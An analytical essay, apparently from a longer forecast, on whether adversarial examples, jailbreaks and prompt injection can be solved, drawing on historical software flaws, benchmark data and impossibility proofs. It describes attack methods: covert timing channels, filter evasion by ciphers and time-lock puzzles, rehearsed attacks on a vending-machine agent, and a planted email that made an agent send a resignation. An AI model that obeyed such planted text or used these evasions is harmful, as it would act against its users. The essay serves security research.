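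James P. Anderson described the buffer overflow attack in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. He explained that a missing check on addresses lets a user insert code and "seize control of the machine" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History*, 2008). In November 1988 the Morris worm, the first to cause widespread disruption on the internet, spread to perhaps 6,000 computers, partly through a buffer overflow that used `gets`, a C function that copies input of any length. `gets` remained in the C standard until 2011.

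The remedy is older than Anderson's study. In a memory-safe language, every array carries its length, and the program checks each position against that length before reading or writing there. If the position is outside the array, the program stops. Tony Hoare's compiler for Algol 60 added such checks in the early 1960s. Multics, an operating system from the same decade, had essentially no buffer overflows because of its programming language and hardware.

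A related flaw, use after free, occurs when a program frees a piece of memory but later uses it again, when it may contain an attacker's data. Java and similar languages prevent this by reclaiming memory only when nothing in the program still refers to it.

These measures remove the flaw by construction. No input can cause the forbidden write, so the program never has to detect an attack. A stack canary instead detects overflows after they happen. The compiler places a secret number in front of the return address, and the function checks that the number is intact before returning. This catches the usual overflow, but not an attacker who learns the number or overwrites something else.

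Checking and reclaiming memory while a program ran slowed it down and gave programmers less control, so people who wrote operating systems and browsers mostly kept to C and C++. The Rust language, whose first stable version came out in 2015, made the remedy practical for them. Its compiler works out in advance when a program will no longer need each piece of memory, and rejects any program that might use a piece after that point. So the wait for a remedy was 43 years if the remedy has to suit operating systems, and zero if it doesn't.

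Business software moved to Java within a few years of its release in 1995. Google began putting Rust into Android in 2021. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% for the first time in 2025. The yearly number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't shrink merely because other flaws increased. Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code, because new code contains a disproportionate share of the flaws.

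Vander Stoep reports one memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++. A single flaw is a tiny sample, but even five would mean only one per million lines. The comparison probably makes Rust look safer than it is, since people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. Rust's memory-safety guarantee also doesn't fully cover the roughly 4% of that code in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of the compiler's rules. The one flaw was in such a block, and Google's engineers caught it before release.

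Other products are further behind. In the usually quoted figures for Microsoft (2019) and Chrome (2020), memory flaws made up about 70% of serious vulnerabilities. Yet Carlini cites Chrome as an example of software that is secure enough, so a product can meet the mature-software standard while a class of flaw remains common in it.

### SQL injection

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998), by the hacker rain.forest.puppy, contains what is generally considered the first description of SQL injection. For example, a website puts the visitor's name between quotation marks in a database command, and the visitor types `' OR '1'='1` as the name. The first mark ends the name, and the rest becomes a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user.

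A parameterised query prevents this because the database works out the command's structure before it receives the name. It then searches its table for someone called `' OR '1'='1` and finds no match. This guarantee covers only values, so a program that lets visitors choose a table or column needs another safeguard, such as a list of permitted choices.

The alternative, filtering out suspicious text, works much less well. *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* (Christey, 2007) describes products whose filters caught only the most common forms of an attack. Their developers also rushed out patches for one input and left closely related inputs vulnerable.

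Database software had offered parameters for years before 1998, largely because they save time by letting programs reuse a command. ODBC, a standard interface between programs and databases, had them in its first version in 1992. In May 1999, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, an advisory by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, warned about programs that used ODBC and failed to quote special characters correctly. Parameters were a better remedy than careful quoting, and ODBC already had them, so the fix did not have to be invented.

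Adoption was slow. PHP, the language behind many early websites, had no parameters in its standard interface to the popular database MySQL. A new interface with parameters arrived in 2004, but PHP's maintainers didn't remove the old one until 2015. Meanwhile, reports of SQL injection in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, rose from 6 in 2001 to 944 in 2006, according to *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* by MITRE, the US nonprofit that runs the catalogue. MITRE attributes the rise in web flaws partly to inexperienced programmers using easy languages such as PHP, and partly to how simple the flaws are to test for.

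In 2007 Christey listed the simplest SQL injections among flaws that "simply should not appear" in carefully built software. SQL injection still ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year before. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of catalogue entries for SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 over that year, though the whole catalogue was also growing.

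These numbers combine hobbyists' web programs with very carefully maintained software. In 2006, SQL injection made up 13.6% of all reported flaws but only 1.6% of those in operating-system vendors' advisories, probably partly because fewer of the vendors' programs use databases.

### The remedy and its adoption

In the table, the wait for adoption starts at the first description or the first suitable remedy, whichever came later. The adoption dates are rough, and those for SQL injection come only from PHP.

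| | Memory corruption, business software | Memory corruption, operating systems | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 1972 | 1972 | 1998 |
| First suitable remedy | Early 1960s | 2015 | 1992 or earlier |
| Wide adoption | Late 1990s | Under way since 2021 | 2004 to 2015 |
| Flaw became rare | In code written in memory-safe languages | Not yet | Not yet |
| Wait for a remedy | None | 43 years | None |
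| Wait for adoption | About 25 years | At least 6 years | 6 to 17 years |

Fixes took longer to adopt than to invent, except in operating systems, where programmers lacked a practical remedy. Cost and convenience explain much of the delay. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) notes that replacing large C and C++ programs can take years and a lot of money. Android's engineers had a reason besides security to switch to Rust. Vander Stoep reports that reviewers spend about 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes, and that engineers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

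Users also have to install the fixes. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that were detected on their systems and already known to be exploited by attackers.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described the problem of letting another person's program process private data, such as a tax return, while being sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The problem has never had a general solution. An AI assistant that reads private email and then obeys a planted instruction is much like Lampson's untrusted program.

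An operating system can stop the program from writing files or sending messages. But if the owner gets a bill for the program's use, the program can encode a few digits of the tax return in the amount. It can also use a covert channel, a route that nobody meant for communication. For example, the program can compute hard for one second to send a 1 and sit idle for one second to send a 0. An accomplice on the same machine reads the message by timing how fast their own work runs.

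Lampson saw that total isolation would prevent leaks, but an isolated program can't use any outside service. The customer could instead fix in advance everything that outsiders can observe, including the program's running time. Every input would then have to take as long as the slowest one. Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage.

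Practitioners have followed that suggestion. A 1985 US Defense Department standard, known as the Orange Book, called a covert channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeded 100 bits a second and accepted channels below 1 bit a second in most settings. Whether that lower limit is safe depends on what the secret is. At 1 bit a second, a one-megabyte file takes about three months to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key takes about two minutes.

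Designers also keep creating new channels by accident. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that used a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, to carry secrets out of protected memory. It leaked up to 503 kilobytes a second, about 40,000 times the Orange Book's threshold for a "high" rate. Companies changed their operating systems, and later their processors, to block the attack. Browser makers made their browsers' clocks less precise and moved websites into separate processes.

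In 2013 researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, stops information from flowing between isolated programs through stored data, but the proof didn't cover leaks through timing. The general problem is still unsolved after 53 years. Companies still rent space on shared computers to customers who don't trust each other, because the remaining leaks are usually too slow or too difficult to exploit.

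### What three cases can support

Two of the three problems have sound remedies. Starting from Laplace's uniform prior, the chance that a similar problem has one is 60%, with a 90% interval from 25% to 90%. The interval is wide because it is based on only three cases.

These cases provide even less evidence about timing, because in two of the table's three columns the remedy existed before anyone described the attack. Those two don't help estimate how long people take to find a remedy that doesn't exist yet, and prompt injection still needs one, if one is possible. The remaining evidence is the 43 years before Rust and the 53 years that the confinement problem has gone unsolved. One solution in 96 years gives a hazard rate of about 1% a year, which happens to match one of the estimates for mathematical conjectures. But with a single solution, the 90% interval runs from 0.05% to 4.9% a year.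 Counting SQL injection as a problem that was solved immediately would double the estimate.

Choosing famous flaws also makes the adoption times look too long. Memory corruption and SQL injection are famous because they have done damage for decades, and few people remember a flaw that went away quickly. Longer lists don't necessarily avoid this problem. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, documented 50 flaws but warned that they had not selected them as a valid statistical sample.

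MITRE's counts for 2001 to 2006 include flaws that are much less well known. The symbolic links in the table are files that redirect to other files. An attacker can use one to make a program overwrite the wrong file. MS-DOS device names are words that Windows reserves, such as "CON", and programs could crash when a visitor requested a file with one of these names.

| Flaw | Reports in 2001 | Reports in 2006 | Place in 2025 |
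|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 279 (19.5%) | 541 (7.8%) | 11th, 14th and 16th, for three kinds |
| SQL injection | 6 (0.4%) | 944 (13.6%) | 2nd |
| Operating-system command injection | 55 (3.8%) | 29 (0.4%) | 9th |
| Symbolic links | 64 (4.5%) | 31 (0.4%) | Outside the top 25 |
| MS-DOS device names | 15 (1.0%) | 2 (0.03%) | Outside the top 25 |

A list of famous cases leaves out flaws like those in the last two rows. But rapid declines were unusual. Of the ten most reported types in 2001, eight had lost more than half their share of reports by 2006. The catalogue had grown almost fivefold, though, so only two types, symbolic links and command injection, had fewer reports. MITRE couldn't tell whether programmers had improved or researchers had stopped looking. Command injection has since returned to the top ten, and in the 2025 data it has more flaws that attackers are known to have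 used than any other type in the top 25.

A remedy for prompt injection might spread faster than parameterised queries did. A company that hosts a model can update it for every customer at once, and AI companies replace their leading models every few months, whereas C programs can stay in use for decades. The remedy would spread more slowly if, like parameterised queries, it required every application developer to separate instructions from data in their own code.

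## Measured progress on the AI problems themselves

Conjectures, ciphers and software flaws are only analogies for the AI problems, which now have measured records of their own. On the usual test for adversarial examples, the best defence resisted attack on 44% of images in 2018 and 74% in 2024. On OpenAI's tests, the share of prompt injections that succeeded fell severalfold within a few months in 2026. A forecaster can extend either trend to estimate when the problem will be solved, but a modest change in the threshold for "solved" can move the date for adversarial examples by more than a decade. For prompt injection, a better attacker can wipe out much of the measured progress at once.

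### Adversarial examples since 2018

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly both before and after any allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so testers run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and count the pictures on which all four fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

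RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks 98 defended classifiers this way and corrects a score when someone reports a stronger attack. An undefended classifier on the list labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0% under attack.

| Year | Best robust accuracy to date |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 66.56% (no new record) |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
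| 2024 | 73.71% |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 73.71% (no new entries) |

The record holder gets 93.68% of unaltered pictures right, so the attacks still turn a right answer into a wrong one on a fifth of the pictures. Its developers used adversarial training, which means attacking a model while training it and teaching it the right labels for the altered pictures. Most of the other leading entries also use it, but recent gains have required much more data. The 2023 record holder was trained on 50 million computer-generated pictures, and the 2024 record holder on 300 million.

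Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the ten most robust defended classifiers were on average 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best undefended classifier. The loss is much larger when the robustness is proven. A classifier from 2020 has a mathematical guarantee of robustness for 32.24% of the pictures, but it labels only 44.73% correctly even when nobody attacks it.

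The table is flat at the end because the list contains no classifier from after 2024, not because newer defences fell short of the record. Researchers may have moved on to language models or stopped submitting their results. The table therefore provides six years of evidence about progress, but almost none about the past two years.

### The cost of human-level robustness

The 2024 record came from a study of how much further the same methods could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million pictures. They then fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a classifier does under attack:

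loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. E is the loss that remains however large N and D get. A and B are constants, though Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on the quality of the generated pictures.

Converted into accuracy, the formula's predictions rise slowly to a plateau near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The record-setting classifier used a little over 10^21, so human performance would take almost a billion times as much computing, or 30 doublings. If the computing used for this test doubled every year from 2024, classifiers would match humans in 2054. If better training methods also halved the requirement every year,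 they would do so in 2039.

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the plateau by showing people the altered pictures that had fooled their best classifier. They estimated that people would also score only about 90% on the test, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, a picture labelled "horse" might no longer look like a horse. The human study was small, but its estimate is consistent with the plateau in the formula. A forecast question that required 95% robust accuracy would therefore resolve "no" even if someone built a classifier that labelled pictures exactly as people do.

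These estimates describe the methods of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms and architectures rather than scale. No classifier added to RobustBench since then tests this conclusion. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues judged that neural networks were still far less robust than human vision.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured the problem by counting dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture is made of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. By one estimate, real photographs of cats vary along only about 20 dimensions. The images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary along about 3,060, including many that look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer extra dimensions, but even the best had far too many. The 16-point gap between 74% and 90% may therefore understate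 how much work remains.

### Extending the line

The table below extends the yearly records in three ways. A straight line through all the records, from 2018 to 2024, rises 4.0 points a year. A line through only the last five rises 2.0 points a year. The final column assumes a ceiling of 90% and a gap below it that shrinks by a constant fraction, about 14% a year.

| Robust accuracy | Line from 2018 | Line from 2020 | Shrinking gap to 90% |
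|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2025 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 85% | 2026 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 89% | 2027 | 2032 | 2043 |
| 95% | 2029 | 2035 | Never |

The forecasts for reaching 80% are only three years apart, but those for 89% span 16 years. All three curves pass fairly close to the recent records, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The first curve has already done badly, since no classifier on the list reached 80% in 2025. Both straight lines also eventually exceed 95%, which the ceiling probably rules out.

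The last column is the most plausible, but it is very sensitive to the threshold. Moving the threshold from 85% to 89% adds 11 years, because each halving of the remaining gap takes almost five years. It also assumes that people keep working on the problem as hard as they did before 2024, which the lack of new entries makes doubtful.

### Language models in 2026

Testers usually separate two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's higher-priority instructions. In an indirect one, an attacker plants instructions in content, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for somebody else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives attack success rates. Its 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*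 (2026), which describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, average attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect injection, average attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect injection, within 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The last row comes from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems. Its 1,810 attacks were meant to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission.

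These are large improvements from one model to the next. On the middle test, Astra let through one-eighteenth as many attacks as its predecessor. OpenAI says the training against GPT-Red left GPT-5.6's normal abilities intact, which would mean the model didn't get its score by refusing tasks.

The gains don't extend evenly to cheaper or less capable models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the less capable GPT-6 Sol scores 99.99% on direct injection and 97.13% on indirect. Cross takes the indirect figure second-hand from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. If all three models took the same test, GPT-6 Sol lets through 2.87% of indirect attacks, only a quarter fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol and about 14 times as many as Astra. A company that chooses a model for its price may therefore benefit little from progress at the frontier.

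The most useful measure of progress on jailbreaks is probably the effort needed to find one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that experts and attack algorithms can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this requires. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that its testers needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological questions on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. That is a 40-fold increase, but both models would still fail a standard that requires having no jailbreaks. OpenAI likewise reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than the company's earlier models, including when an automated attacker adjusts its approach over a conversation.

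An attack success rate also can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a success, such as the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5's reviews of flawed code. A government that treats one narrow jailbreak as disqualifying is in effect setting a threshold of zero for that type of request, whatever the average over thousands of other requests. The dispute could have gone the same way even if the model's average failure rate had been ten times lower.

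### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At GPT-6 Sol's reported rate of 2.87%, that chance is 25% in 10 attempts and 95% in 100. At Astra's 0.21%, it is 2% in 10 attempts, 19% in 100 and 88% in 1,000. With a 14-fold lower success rate, the attacker needs about 14 times as many attempts for the same chance, which may be a serious obstacle for a person but a minor one for a program.

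However, real attempts are rarely independent, partly because success rates can differ greatly between tasks, which an average can hide. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's tasks are vulnerable, that an attack on one of those succeeds 57.4% of the time, and that attacks on the rest always fail. The average success rate is again 2.87%, but repeated attacks can never succeed on more than 5% of the tasks.

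| Attempts on one task | Independent attempts | Only 5% of tasks vulnerable, task chosen at random | Attacker knows which tasks are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 57% |
| 10 | 25% | 5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% | Over 99% |

The formula can greatly overestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying one randomly chosen task, and greatly underestimate it when the attacker picks the target. Repeating the same text also raises the attacker's chances less than the formula implies, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

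Attackers can also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are better. They may even make all their failed attempts in private. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real one and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order and cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. A defender who saw only the live system would have had few failed attempts to notice. Where attackers can't practise like this, a company can keep n small, and so lower the chance of a breach, by detecting failed attacks and blocking whoever sent them.

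### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release. The contestants were trying to beat other models and could not study Astra and adjust. Attackers who adapt to Astra will presumably exceed the 8.5% success rate of these attacks.

Developers also train against known attacks, which makes a test built from similar attacks too easy. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections generated by GPT-Red, then reported that GPT-Red's direct injections almost never worked on it. OpenAI improved on this in Astra's test on known jailbreaks by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but the prompts were still a fixed set. OpenAI had also designed them to break its earlier models, so comparing Astra with those models makes it look better than it would on a neutral set.

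Attack success rates can depend more on the attacker than on the model. OpenAI had human testers and GPT-Red attack the older GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios. The humans succeeded in 13% of them, which on its own would have suggested that GPT-5.1 was fairly secure, but GPT-Red succeeded in 84%.

Researchers have also repeatedly defeated published defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly, and published the results before the conference. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues tested 13 more, most of them no more than about a year old, and defeated all 13. In October 2025 a team led by Milad Nasr tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, some only months old. The team got past all 12, most of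 them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

In total, 32 of the 34 defences failed, counting the partial failure, compared with 33 of the 69 submissions to NIST's cryptography competition. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI defences, because people trying to demonstrate a weakness tend to choose defences that look weak. This selection bias affects the 2018 group least, since it covered every defence of its kind that the conference had accepted, and seven of those nine failed. The AI defences also failed much sooner than the ciphers, within months or about a year rather than over six years.

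The pattern continued after the 2020 review. In 2024, a defence that combined many altered versions of each picture had a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record. Within about three months, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) showed that an attack designed for it reduced this to 11%. Even RobustBench's standard attacks, which testers chose for their reliability, sometimes overestimate a defence's robustness. One 2021 entry led the list until 2024 with a score of 71.28% against them, but a stronger attack lowered it to 64.20%.

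According to the 2024 evaluation, adversarial training is the one exception to the record of failure among defences that lack a proof. Such defences have kept most of their measured robustness for years, and OpenAI's work with GPT-Red applies the same idea to prompt injection. This is a reason to take the recent gains more seriously than those of the 12 defences that failed in 2025. The long-run outlook is less encouraging, because on CIFAR-10 adversarial training gained 22 points in its first two years and only 8 in the next four.

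### Dates for prompt injection

Prompt injection doesn't yet have a trend line comparable to the one for pictures. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests because recent models got nearly everything right, so tests tend to disappear before they produce a long series of results. Gray Swan's result provides two points, 27.0% and 8.5%, a 3.2-fold drop. OpenAI's test of indirect injection shows an 18-fold drop over the same step.

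The table shows when the success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test would fall below three thresholds if OpenAI repeated such a step every six months after September 2026.

| Threshold | 3.2-fold drop per step | 18-fold drop per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | August 2027 | January 2027 |
| 0.1% | August 2028 | June 2027 |
| 0.01% | August 2029 | November 2027 |

At the slower rate, meeting a threshold ten times stricter takes one extra year. This is much better than the forecast for adversarial examples, where the last few percentage points before the ceiling take a decade or more, but mainly because this forecast assumes that nothing stops the decline. Two data points are too few to show whether the decline has a floor. If 2% of scenarios contained injections that even a careful reader would mistake for the user's wishes, the curve would flatten at 2% and none of the three forecasts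 would ever come true.

A new attacker could also shift the whole curve. For GPT-5.1, replacing human testers with GPT-Red multiplied the measured success rate by 6.5, enough to undo one and a half of the slower steps. The dates are best read as forecasts of when today's attacks will stop working on OpenAI's best model, and they are probably too early for a threshold that must hold under adaptive attack. They don't apply directly to Carlini's question, which is about open-weight models, because OpenAI hasn't published Astra's weights.

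## Whether some of these problems can never be solved

An attack success rate can fall every year without ever reaching zero. Since 2018, researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some attacks on AI systems always exist. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI each concluded that prompt injection may be permanent. Most of these arguments concern the strictest meaning of "solved", a proof that no attack works. They matter much less for whether a model could be as secure as Linux or Chrome.

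### Pictures near a boundary

In a space with many dimensions, almost every point of a region is close to its edge. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used this fact to find limits that apply to every classifier. A picture is a list of n numbers, which we can treat, for simplicity, as a point on a sphere of radius 1. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each label. If the "cat" region covers at most half of the sphere, the other labels cover at least half. When n is large, nearly every point on the sphere is close to any set that large, so most points labelled "cat" are close to a point with another label.

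Let V be the highest density of cat pictures anywhere on the sphere, as a multiple of the density they would have if spread evenly. A random cat picture is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of another label, with a probability of at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" proves a limit that applies wherever a classifier draws its boundaries, as long as the class in question gets no more than half of the space. The proof treats pictures as points on a sphere of radius 1. If a class is spread evenly over the sphere and each picture has 3,072 numbers, as CIFAR-10 pictures do, then all but about one in 7 million pictures in that class are either already misclassified or can be misclassified by moving them a distance of at most 0.1.

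But V = 1 would mean that photographs of cats are spread over the sphere like random noise. If they all fit into a ten-millionth of the sphere, V is at least 10 million, the formula gives a negative number and the theorem guarantees nothing. Real photographs are probably far more concentrated than that, since cat photographs vary along only about 20 of the 3,072 dimensions, by the estimate that Salvatore and colleagues used. The guarantee also depends on how changes are measured. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound for pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, but it guarantees almost nothing when the change to each pixel is limited, as it is in the usual test.

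*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that pictures come from a smooth generator, which turns d random numbers into a picture. Moving the generator's input by one unit moves the picture by at most L. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, a change of size 2L is enough to alter the label of at least 83% of them. Whether that change is small depends on d. If L is 1 and pictures are scaled to be about as large as the generator's input, the change is 2% of a typical picture's size when d is 10,000, but an easily noticeable 46% when d is 20.

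Both theorems cover every way of labelling pictures, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues accept that this means either small changes can fool people too, or natural pictures don't come from a smooth generator with many dimensions. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the CIFAR-10 test, which suggests that the limit there is well above the current record of 74%. However, their study used pictures altered to fool a classifier, and ones altered to fool people might have lowered the score.

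Later work extended the theory but did not settle the practical question. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes limits that apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) covers a common type of image network, but with random weights instead of trained ones.

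Shafahi and colleagues call their title question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed". Every set of pictures has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the attacker's strength and how distance is measured, and nobody can calculate it for real photographs. The theorems therefore rule out perfect robustness once the allowed changes are large enough. They don't show that a change of 8/255 per pixel is large enough, or that 85% robust accuracy is impossible.

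### Any behaviour a model can show

The best-known impossibility result for jailbreaks is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with a small weight α. Text typical of the ill-behaved component makes that component more likely to produce what comes next. Each such sentence multiplies that component's odds by about e^β, where β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart.

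Suppose α is e^−20, or two in a billion, and β is 10. Two sentences bring the odds to even, and a third makes them 22,000 to one in favour of bad behaviour. In general, the attacker needs a prompt of about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences

to bring the model within ε of the ill-behaved component's average score. Because α appears inside a logarithm, safety training that makes the behaviour a million times rarer forces the attacker to write only 1.4 more sentences. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds another 0.7.

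These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. They couldn't extract a real ill-behaved component, so they trained a copy of the model to express unpleasant attitudes and used it to write the prompts. The original model began to express these attitudes after about three sentences. They also estimated that β was five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the version without safety training. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

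An attacker can easily write three sentences, so if the theorem's assumptions held for dangerous behaviour in a current model, it would rule out practical security as well as a proof of security. But the assumptions may not hold. The ill-behaved component has to stay bad whatever the prompt, and it has to stay distinguishable as the text gets longer. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but this doesn't guarantee that it contains such a component. The theorem also uses a score for how bad each single sentence is, and a model can write several pages of rude or menacing sentences without giving a correct recipe for a nerve agent. The result most clearly rules out a guarantee against prompts of any length for a model whose training has only made bad behaviour rare. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting the length of prompts could help in theory.

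### What a filter can miss

A company could leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, so no filter can recognise all malware. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

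Their other proof covers texts of limited length. A user can ask a model to encrypt its answer, and encrypted bomb instructions are as harmful as the originals in the hands of someone who can decrypt them. For any harmless text, there is some cipher that turns a harmful text into it. If the filter can't identify the user's cipher and must block every text that could be a disguise, it has to block everything.

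This standard is stricter than anyone needs. The user normally has to describe the cipher to the model, so a filter that reads the whole conversation can reject the request. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user could hide the description in complicated code. A filter could also reject code it can't follow, though it would then reject some innocent code too. They also describe a harder case, the mosaic prompt, in which someone asks for the components of ransomware in separate conversations. Each component may be harmless alone, so a filter that judges each answer separately won't catch it.

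Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that are much faster than the model they protect. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like an ordinary prompt, and only the model has enough time to open it.

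The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe. It also constructs a model that opens them and follows the instructions inside, and Ball and colleagues admit that this model's behaviour may be "contrived". They show that a fast prompt filter can't protect some models, which is a much weaker result than showing it for every model. A further theorem shows that filters that check answers can fail even when they have more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients.

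Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run financial programs. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw that had looked purely theoretical and stole over $60 million. But some theoretical flaws, like the one in AES, have stayed theoretical. The filter theorems rule out proving that a system is safe by leaving an untrusted model unchanged and adding an external filter that takes little compute. They don't apply to methods that change the model itself.

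### The official view of prompt injection

Government agencies and companies have mostly relied on a simpler argument, which compares prompt injection with SQL injection. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that parameterised queries enforce a distinction between instructions and data that databases already make, while training a model to prefer instructions, or marking text as data, tries to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C sees a "good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. David C's article advises against using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

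Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. OpenAI had trained a model to attack its browser agent. In one test, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's stated goal is an agent that people can trust like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". That is close to the mature-software standard, which OpenAI evidently considers achievable.

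The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, has gone further and said that prompt injection cannot be fixed. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency recommends controls in the harness, the software around the model. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel used the milder phrase "unresolved problem", according to Poireault.

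These statements agree, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they are all based on the same kind of model and the same failed defences. The SQL comparison also depends on how current models work. Even if this architecture can't be fixed, the problem is permanent only if useful agents will always use it. A better reason for pessimism is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in an email, the email is both data and instructions, and a boundary between the two can't determine which requests the agent should refuse.

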